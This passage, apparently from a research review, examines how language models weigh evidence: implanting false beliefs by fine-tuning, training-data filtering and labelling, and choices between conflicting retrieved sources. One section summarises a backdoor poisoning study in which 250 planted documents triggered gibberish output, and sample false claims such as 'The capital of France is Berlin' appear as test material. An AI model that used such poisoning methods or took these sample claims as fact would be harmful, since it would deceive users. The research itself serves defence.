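Slocum and colleagues found that the easiest false claims to implant in a model were those to which it already assigned the highest probability. They measured this probability before training, using multiple-choice questions, and it accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

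Bayes' rule also implies that an implausible claim needs more evidence. Suppose each document comes from an independent source that is right 70% of the time, so each one multiplies the odds by 7/3. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 100 would need six documents to become more likely than not, and one with odds of 1 to a million would need 17. Models needed far more documents in practice, but the pattern was similar. They usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and training on more helped instill egregious claims.

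In other ways, the model's updates were far from Bayesian. All the documents came from the same process, so a learner who knew this should have counted them as roughly one source. However many documents it produced, one such source would raise odds of 1 to 100 only to a probability of about 2%. Yet the model's belief kept growing with the number of documents. For the more plausible claims, training many times on a smaller set worked about as well as training once on the full set, although rereading a page provides no new evidence. A notice that a document is false should also bring its likelihood ratio down to 1 or below, whether the claim is plausible or absurd.

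The link with prior plausibility is weak evidence that models weigh testimony as Bayes' rule requires, because any learner that changes its mind gradually will take longer to accept a claim further from what it already believes.

### When the answer and the decision differ

A model's answer to a direct question may not show how much it has learned from a false document. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and matching models on true statements. The models trained on false statements gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8–100% of the time.

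They then used the models' answers in a guessing game with eight cards, each naming a city. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. Compared with true training, false training increased the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points.

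These percentages aren't directly comparable, since one test has two options and the other needs several answers about eight. But the contrast with the oven software is large. The most likely reason is the training text, because the statements about capitals were short and repetitive. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents made little difference to a model's answers to direct questions about a false claim, but greatly improved its use of the claim in other tasks.

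The direct question could also make a model look better than it was. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones and later trained the models on the truth. The models then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never seen the false statements picked it in 88.4% of games after the same correction. Corrected models scored 82.7% when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

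Real misinformation had a similar effect. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. There, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, but police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

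### Training on falsehoods with corrections

Developers could also use false claims to teach a model what to reject. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose fine-tuning models on false claims that fact-checkers have labelled and corrected. They recommend that such claims make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. They tried this with 1,611 false claims on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models' average score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of new false claims they rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%.

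Some of this carried over to other subjects. A model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. Raza and colleagues think models can learn to recognise typical features of misinformation, such as invented citations and vague phrases like "some experts believe".

The rejection test contained only false claims, though, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The higher TruthfulQA scores suggest that the models learned more than to reject everything, and their general knowledge hardly suffered. But the researchers warn that too much of this training could make a model refuse reasonable questions about topics such as vaccines. Their results don't show how often the models rejected true claims.

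Labels worked here although notices on false documents mostly failed, probably because of what the model learned to produce in each case. A model trained on a false document with a notice still has to predict hundreds of words that treat the claim as true. In the vaccine method, the false claim comes first and the model learns to produce the correction.

### Do the results conflict?

The experiments with tags and those with credentials seem to give conflicting results on whether models treat claims differently depending on the source. But the experiments differed in whether the model could use the cue to predict anything else in its training data.

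| Experiment | Cue | Did it predict other fine-tuning data? | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Random tag | Yes | Small but significant |
| Li and colleagues | Name of an invented newspaper | Yes | Grew as support became more unequal |
| Slocum and colleagues | People and institutions cited | No | Little or none |
| Slocum and colleagues | Notice that the document is false | No | Mainly on egregious claims |

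In the first stage, a model that ignored the random tags would have predicted the answers less accurately. But in each version of the cake documents, every document supported the same temperature, so the name of a famous cookery school didn't help the model predict anything.

This can't fully explain the difference, because the model had already been trained on a lot of text in pretraining. If that had taught it to learn more from documents that cite respected institutions, the real names should have made the false claims more convincing. The result is therefore evidence against a strong habit of that kind, at least in this model. But a web page can mention Oxford without coming from Oxford, so the names may not have been a good sign of accuracy in pretraining either.

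A small effect could also have gone unnoticed, because with 40,000 documents on one side and none on the other, some of the belief scores were already close to their maximum. Li and colleagues gave the two sides equal numbers of documents, which makes a slight preference much easier to see.

The result for the notices is harder to explain, since a model will have read many warnings during pretraining that something is false. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, so that the model could rely only on the words' ordinary meaning. The model did better with the "is" definitions when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as where the person had lived. A cue that is obvious to a human reader may therefore have little effect unless training has made it useful to the model.

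Training can make a model believe most claims that carry a particular cue. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to make models believe whatever appeared inside a special tag in the prompt. They then believed 74–100% of new false facts from two public datasets. The models could read the tag as they answered, so this doesn't show that a tag on a training document could have as strong an effect.

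A more direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could first train a model on documents in which claims from one set of real institutions fit the rest of the data and claims from another set don't. They could then train it on new false claims, with equal numbers of documents attributed to each set. If the model believed claims from the first set more, that would suggest credentials failed earlier because of the experimental setup. If it believed both equally, the effect of the random tags might not extend to ordinary documents.

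## Should doubtful documents be removed from training data, down-weighted or labelled?

Developers can't count on a language model to discount unreliable documents on its own, so they do some of the weighing before training starts. They can remove a doubtful document, use it less often than a more reliable one, or label it with its source.

Removing doubtful documents would usually hurt a learner that can weigh sources, because a page that is right 60% of the time is still some evidence. But removal may help a learner that gives every page an equal vote, as in the earlier example where one accurate source did better alone than in a majority vote with four weaker ones.

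Down-weighting a document treats reliability as a matter of degree and assumes that the developer can estimate it. Labelling leaves the estimate to the model. It also suits documents that mislead only out of context. The 60 mg and 90 mg pages about paracetamol may each be accurate about one country, so removing either would lose a fact, while a label could show which country each page describes.

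### What quality filters measure

The web is too large for people to read and grade, so developers usually leave the removal to a quality classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the common method:

1. Choose a small set of documents that seem good, such as Wikipedia articles or helpful answers from Reddit.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell these documents from ordinary web pages.
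3. Score every web page by how likely the classifier thinks it is to belong to the good set.
4. Keep the pages with the highest scores.

If the classifier is ideal, and sees equal numbers of good documents and ordinary pages, the score of a page is:

score = P(page | good set) / [P(page | good set) + P(page | ordinary web)]

The ranking therefore depends on a likelihood ratio, like the ones used earlier to weigh reports, but this one compares the hypothesis that a page came from the good set with the hypothesis that it came from the ordinary web. It doesn't measure whether the page is true, so a false page that reads like an encyclopedia article can score very well.

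Nait Saada and colleagues found that stricter filtering generally improved small models' answers to school science questions but often made the models worse at predicting the text of the good set. The filter seems to help mostly by removing pages that resemble the worst web pages. The researchers conclude that the filter's scores reflect something close to similarity of style or subject.

Another method is to have a language model rate a sample of pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and train a smaller model to copy its ratings. FineWeb-Edu, a popular open dataset, was filtered this way. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports a test of such filters in which a language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and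 scores rose in all 26 subject areas. About 6% of pages went from a score of 2 or less to the usual passing score of 3.

Some of that rise may be deserved, since a clearer page can be more educational. But the rewriting presumably left any false claims in place, so a filter that responds to such rewriting is a poor way to screen them out. The original ratings may also be too generous. On 100 pages, human raters gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, although the researchers had picked pages where rewriting made a large difference.

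Developers also disagree about what quality is. The criteria in *Gaperon* (2025) include grammar, while one of the classifiers in *FLUX* (2026) identifies pages that resemble benchmark questions. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model of that name, the examples of good text included conversations with chatbots.

Classifiers can rate pages differently from people. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared two widely used open classifiers with human judgments on a small set of deliberately tricky pages, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Each classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a good page above a bad one, so guessing would score 0.5. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52 and DCLM's scored 0.65. The company's own classifier scored 0.91 and also made training more efficient, but its developers measured efficiency by how well models predicted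 held-out text, which doesn't test whether the text is true.

Quality filters probably remove some falsehoods, since a lot of spam is both badly written and false. However, they also remove many accurate pages. Suppose 10% of pages on a subject are wrong, and a filter removes 70% of the wrong pages and 55% of the right ones. About 7% of the remaining pages are still wrong.

The kind of errors left in the training data may matter more than their number. Krestnikov trained small models that could partly overcome random errors, but not errors that all followed one rule. A developer might therefore gain more by removing a few sites that repeat the same false claim than by removing many careless ones. Removing such sites before training also seems better than correcting the model later, since Tian and Rizoiu found that later training on the truth could fix a model's direct answers without fixing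 the decisions that depended on them.

### How much of each source to use

Developers also decide how often a model sees each kind of source. They measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Olmo 3 developers had about 9.3 trillion tokens available and used 5.9 trillion, counting repeats:

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.6 |
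| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.8 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.7 |

The model was trained on the average maths web page more than four times and the average Wikipedia article less than once, a roughly sixfold difference. The developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on a set of tests, and used the results to predict the best mixture. Their tests emphasised science, maths and code, so the weights mostly show which sources help with those tests rather than which are trustworthy.

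Some developers also weighted individual web pages by quality score. One example in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. Reflection AI kept the top 45% of its English web text and repeated the best of it about twice.

Repeating a page is a crude way to give it more weight. Suppose two independent pages that are each right 90% of the time give one answer, and two that are each right 60% of the time give another. If the two answers start out equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the first 97% likely. If a developer includes each of the better pages five times, a model that only matched frequencies would give the first answer a probability of 10/12, or 83%. It would give the same 83% if there were only one page on each side, because repetition can't account for the added confidence that independent agreement between good sources justifies.

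Repeated text is also often a poor substitute for new text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating Wikipedia text twice did little harm, but repeating it more made models considerably worse at predicting similar text. Repeated maths text worked nearly as well as new maths text, but results for code and medical text worsened as repeats replaced new text. A developer who trusts only a small set of medical pages therefore can't get the benefit of a large set by repeating the small one.

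### Is a duplicate a copy or a confirmation?

The web already contains a lot of repetition that no developer chose. After their first simple filters, Olmo 3's developers had 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and then removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. Without deduplication, a page would get extra weight just because many sites had reposted it.

An exact copy of a page isn't an independent investigation, but it is still evidence that the page is correct if people are more likely to repost correct pages than wrong ones. Suppose ten sites decide independently whether to repost a page, and each is 1.2 times as likely to repost a correct page as a wrong one. Ten reposts then multiply the odds that the page is correct by about 6. If one company owns all ten sites and makes a single decision for all of them, the ten reposts multiply the odds by only 1.2.

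Some developers treat duplication as a sign of quality. *K2-V2* (2025) describes removing duplicates and then repeating the remaining documents according to how many duplicates they had. A document with two to five duplicates got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 got a weight of 10. The weight rises much more slowly than the count because the developers consider the number of duplicates only an indirect sign of quality.

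The most copied pages may not deserve the most weight. *FineWeb2* (2025), which presents a dataset covering more than 1,000 languages, compared how often its other filters rejected documents with different numbers of duplicates. In French and most other languages checked, the filters rejected a larger share of the documents that appeared only once or most often than of those in between. Text that appears thousands of times is often a template or a standard notice, which sites copy without judging whether it is true. *FineWeb2* therefore gave the most weight to documents whose number of duplicates had the lowest rejection rate, and this improved the models trained on the dataset. How many copies to keep is still an open question. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that the number should depend on both the length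 of the repeated text and how often it appears.

Deduplication compares wording, so it can't show whether two pages got their facts from the same place. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content survive even aggressive deduplication. Olmo 3's search for repeated passages covered only those of at least 500 bytes, which is several sentences. If a hundred sites had copied one wrong dose into otherwise different pages, all hundred pages would probably have remained. Pages from two hospitals that had independently reached the same dose would also have remained. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need something like the bookshop study's search for shared mistakes, which is much harder to do across the whole web.

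### Training with web addresses

Labelling keeps the documents and gives the model information about them. The idea grew partly out of research on junk data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) recounts that Allen-Zhu and Li showed on artificial data that adding a special token to credible documents could help a model learn. They guessed that adding a domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to every document would have a similar effect.

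In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labelling real web pages by source. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name before each document and trained the model to predict only the text after it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% across ten tests. A model trained without the names averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

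To see why a label might help, consider a model that doesn't have one. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains that such a model must guess the source from the text so far, and that its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

P(next word | text) = sum over sources of P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

Suppose hospital pages give "60" as the paracetamol limit 90% of the time and forum posts 40% of the time. If the opening of a page is equally likely to come from either, the model should give "60" a probability of 65%. If a label shows that the page comes from a hospital, the probability should be 90%.

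The names may matter less than expected. Gao and colleagues replaced them with meaningless codes and concluded that the labels mainly help the model group documents by source. This fits the earlier experiment with random tags, in which a model could learn something about a source even though the source's tag was meaningless.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a similar benefit from labelling documents with their full web addresses, but only when each test question came after five solved examples. With those examples, the labelled model reached the same average score after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Without them, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' exact method, possibly because they used different data, models and testing software.

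Labelling documents with their quality scores gave no speed-up in that study. This could have meant that quality scores contain nothing useful, but the scores had only three levels. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tried scores with ten times as many levels and found about the same saving as with web addresses. Detailed descriptions of a page's topic and format also did better than broad categories:

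| Label before each document | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, finer levels | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, broad | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, detailed | 47.3% |

Using both the address and the finer quality score sped up early training but ended up no better than using no label. The best label's 40% saving in training data corresponded to an improvement of only one percentage point after 100 billion tokens, because even large amounts of extra training were adding little by then.

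### Do labels make a model trust better sources?

These experiments measured how fast models learned and how well they did on general tests. They didn't give a model conflicting claims from good and bad sources and check which claims its answers reflected. Gao and colleagues' labelled model did score 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary model. But the ordinary model scored 37.8% with more training, so the labelled model's higher score may just be another sign of faster learning.

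A model can also learn to predict what a source will say without learning whether to believe it, as with the conspiracy site mentioned earlier. When a parent asks about the dose, the question has no label, so the model may go back to averaging what hospitals and forums say.

Developers can try labelling the question with a source. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before questions that needed common sense, their model's score rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. With the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, the score was 53.6%. The model had learned to answer differently depending on the apparent source, which is useful, but someone still had to choose the address.

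Labels can also do harm. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings of symbols generated by 32 artificial grammars. For some models, half the strings carried labels identifying the grammar. The researchers then tested whether each model could finish an unlabelled string grammatically. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, while one trained with labels that fully identified the grammar never did. Given the first 25, they did about equally well, at 82% and 83%.

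The model trained with labels was worse at working out the grammar from a few symbols. A short medical question might cause similar trouble because it gives few clues about what kind of source should answer it. However, real web pages differ from artificial grammars, and Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's labelled model did no worse than the ordinary one on short prompts.

The case for labels is stronger when conflicting answers are each right in some context. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping information about place in news text during pretraining. Most of the benefit probably came from web addresses, partly because they often include a country code. A place label could help a model separate British from American advice on paracetamol, and a date could help it separate old advice from new. At least one released model has already been trained with labels. *Step 3.5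 Flash* (2026) describes putting each document's type, language, subject and source before its text.

### A few bad documents in a good source

Deliberate attacks make a source's average quality a much less useful basis for deciding how to treat it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added a few malicious documents to the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

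The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

A site with a million sound pages and 250 malicious ones would be 99.975% sound, and any filter that judged it by its average would let it through. Giving the site less weight wouldn't reliably help either. If the developer used a random half of its pages, about 125 of the malicious ones would remain, and an attacker could plant twice as many to compensate. The average shows how much harm to expect from a randomly picked page, but attackers choose their pages deliberately, so developers need to check individual documents even on sites they trust.

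This doesn't show that 250 pages could convince a model of a false paracetamol limit. Nothing else in the training data was about the phrase used in the experiment, so nothing contradicted the malicious documents. A false dose would be contradicted by every page that gives the right one. When Souly and colleagues taught a model a different hidden behaviour and then continued training on clean text, the behaviour slowly weakened. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to implant a false belief, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data was deliberately included to contradict it.

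### Letting the model filter by its own beliefs

A developer might instead assess each claim by whether the model already represents it as true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers split the training texts into single claims and removed the doubtful ones. They identified these by either checking each claim against a Wikipedia article or using a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true.

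For biographies by one of the models, Mistral 7B, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported was as follows:

| Text used for fine-tuning | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by the probe | 66.9% |
| The model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

The best result came from text that was less accurate than Wikipedia. The researchers attribute this to Wikipedia containing many facts the model doesn't know. Training on those facts may teach the model to make confident claims about unfamiliar people, which leads it to make up similar claims. But the best version made only about 10 claims per biography instead of 63, and it refused to answer 29% of the time.

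This is a form of expectation-based updating and has the same weakness. Suppose a model is wrongly confident that the British limit for paracetamol is 90 mg per kilogram. The filter would tend to keep pages that repeat the mistake and remove pages that correct it, and further training could then make the model more confident. The study didn't test whether errors become entrenched. But in one case, the probe for Llama 2 rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, which shows that a model's own judgment can fail badly on accurate text.

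The researchers trained the probes on claims they had already checked against Wikipedia, using 250 people for the biographies and 199 terms for the medical definitions. So the method still needs some trusted testimony at the start, though much less than checking every claim would.

Filtering documents by what the model already believes makes more sense in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Leaving out unfamiliar facts can help stop a model from talking about things it doesn't know, but when the aim is to teach it new facts, the same filter could remove the documents it most needs. A developer who still wanted to use such a filter could first test it on questions the model is known to get wrong, to see whether it keeps the pages with the right answers.

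## How do language models choose between retrieved sources that disagree?

Suppose the parent asks a language model about the 900 mg dose, and search software puts all three paracetamol pages into the model's input. By Bayes' rule, a feature of a page should affect the model's answer only if it is more common on pages that are right than on pages that are wrong. A good record meets this standard, but the page's position in the input and the number of copies the software happened to fetch do not. To find out which features affect a model's answer, researchers usually change one and keep the rest of the input the same.

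### Relevance and style

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, ran an early test of how models choose between conflicting sources. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and web pages supporting each answer. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", then had to choose an answer. A paragraph's win rate was how often the model chose its answer when it was paired with different opposing paragraphs. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM).

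Relevance to the question mattered most. Models sided with a paragraph substantially more often when a line was added at the top stating which question it addressed. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect, or made models side with the paragraph less often.

The added line deserves no weight, because anyone can put it on a false page as easily as on a true one. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, because another language model had written them into the text and the models under test couldn't look them up. References on real pages probably deserve some weight, but not much from a reader who can't check them.

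The paragraphs came without web addresses or dates, so the models had only the text to use. Some only appeared to disagree. When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page described the Old World species and another described snakes in the southern United States.

### Which kinds of source models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much the source itself matters. They gave each model pairs of tables about an invented person, place or organisation. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The sources were invented too, so no real newspaper's reputation could influence the result. The study used 7,440 pairs and showed each in both orders.

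The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured preference for a source as follows:

preference = P(its answer, with sources named) − P(its answer, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives one date of birth a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 70% when that date comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original 55% removes any tendency to favour that date for other reasons.

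All the models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

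Preferring government agencies seems reasonable for a date of birth, which a civil registry is likely to have right, but less so on a subject where the agency has a reason to mislead. Follower counts are weaker evidence, since people can attract followers without being accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source affects how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim. Anyone who controls the text can therefore get a model to give it more weight by falsely attributing it to an agency.

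Asking a model which source is more credible doesn't reliably show which one it will follow. Direct questions produced the same preference as the tables, but more strongly, in 139 of 195 comparisons, and the opposite preference in 38.

The models also rarely declined to choose. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", only two of the 13 ever gave it an average probability above 50%, even though nothing in the unattributed tables favoured either answer.

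### What happens when a source is repeated

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side more support against a single government agency. They did this in three ways:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

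All 13 models preferred the government's answer when the social media table appeared once, even with two users' names. They switched to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user.

The models changed their preferences nearly five times as much when they saw a second copy of one user's table as when a second user agreed with the first. This is almost the reverse of what Bayes' rule requires. Suppose agencies are right 90% of the time and users 60%, and there are only two possible answers. If one agency disagrees with one user, the agency's answer has an 86% probability of being right. A second, independent user who agrees with the first would lower that to 80%, while a second copy of the first user's table should leave it at 86%, because a copy adds no evidence.

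Paraphrases can have a similar effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contentious questions with about nine web documents each. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models either different documents that opposed their initial answers or paraphrases of a single opposing document.

| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
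|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The differences are modest for 200 questions, but they are all in the same direction. When a model changed its answer, it took fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama, different documents worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew. Repetition also had less effect when the input already contained a document on each side.

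In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) found a very different result when every document supported the right answer. They asked four Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, about invented events. Llama 3.1 8B was right 72.6% of the time with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, 71.6% with five paraphrases and 87.8% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post.

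These results are compatible. The models in the last experiment only had to find an answer. A second copy of a passage that a model has misread is unlikely to help, but a different account of the same event might be clearer. Repetition misleads a model when it is choosing between answers and all the copies support the same one. Formatting matters too. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that splitting the same words into more records increased their influence by 10 to 33 percentage points.

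### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, to imitate a frozen copy of itself. The copy saw each pair of tables without repetition. The model in training saw the same pair both with and without a repeated table, and the training penalised it for departing from the copy's answers:

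penalty = 0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

Each difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The 0.8 term trains the model to answer as if it had seen each table once, and the 0.2 term helps it keep its original preferences.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, while the tests used government agencies and social media users. The researchers also added a prompt about credibility. The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs:

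| Government agency against | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for the agency without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A table with no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| A social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. But it preserves those preferences whether or not they are justified, and it could teach a model to ignore real agreement. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above a single table, an arrangement that had little influence on any of the original models. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) points out that a second noisy report from a shared source can still add some evidence, so an instruction to count each source once may discount repeated reports too much.

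### Real websites and brands

Models seem much worse at telling reliable news sites from unreliable ones than at telling agencies from social media users. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used 132 real news sites with published reliability ratings. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of the sites gave a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

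The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model, a more reliable site changed the answer more than a less reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the models ignored reliability. The size of the change was almost uncorrelated with a site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

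Some of this may be reasonable, because a model that already has the right answer shouldn't change it for any site. The comparison was also harder than the one between agencies and social media users, since every source was a news site. But the models could rate the sites more accurately than their answers suggested. When the researchers had them rate each site first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. Their answers then followed these ratings moderately well (a correlation of 0.46), but the answers' correlation with published reliability was still only 0.09.

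A learner should also weigh a retrieved claim against what it already knows. The models in this study abandoned a correct answer in 8.2% of all trials and kept one in 28.3%. GPT-5 did better than most, keeping its correct answers 92% of the time when the site's figure was wrong. A model can easily give up an answer it seemed sure of. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added misleading context to 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Misleading material may be especially effective when it matches a mistake the model was already inclined to make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt such errors more often than others.

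Models can strongly prefer particular real sources, even if those preferences don't match the sources' reliability. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found such preferences especially in large models. The preferences were also similar across models, so asking several models may not remove the bias.

These preferences can affect what people buy. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 AI agents that searched for items such as products, hotels and academic papers. When a preferred source offered an item that met one fewer requirement than an item from a disfavoured source, agents chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never chose the worse item when the sources were swapped.

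If a hotel listing doesn't mention parking, the booking site's reputation is a fair basis for a guess, but it should matter much less when both listings being compared give the answer. Song and colleagues found that supplying missing information reduced agents' preference for certain sources, so some of that preference probably came from such guesses. They also found that training an agent to choose better items can teach it to use the source as a shortcut for judging quality.

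### Statistics that cannot be right

A careful reader would also check whether a source's evidence makes sense. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with an imaginary workplace message thread. Four sources gave estimates of the same quantity: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party. The threads covered customer retention, returns on advertising and the prevalence of a disease. The researchers changed how the analyst supported a figure and measured how much the model relied on it:

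reliance = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

Suppose the others' estimates of customer retention average 82% and the analyst's estimate is 49%. A model that ignores the analyst will answer 82% and score 0, one that adopts the analyst's figure will score 1, and one that answers 60% will score 0.67.

Sometimes the analyst gave only a figure, sometimes a figure and a sensible method, and sometimes a figure, a sensible method and statistics. In one version, the statistics were impossible. For example, the analyst estimated retention at 75% from 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. Random sampling alone should make that interval about 73.3% to 76.7%, nearly 60 times as wide.

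The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, describing a sensible method greatly increased the models' reliance on the analyst's figure. Valid statistics increased it further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase. But a jargon-heavy description of a method that didn't suit the task had almost no effect.

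Reporting impossible statistics should have made the analyst less credible than reporting none. Someone who reports an impossible interval has either made a serious mistake or invented the numbers, and both are reasons to doubt the rest of the analysis.

The models could often find these faults when given only the analyst's claim and instructions to review its statistics. They also criticised every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that identified the actual fault. All six models identified the fault at least 95% of the time for the retention interval. Five identified it 75% to 97% of the time for the disease statistics, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. None exceeded 23% for the advertising statistics, where finding the fault required specialist knowledge.

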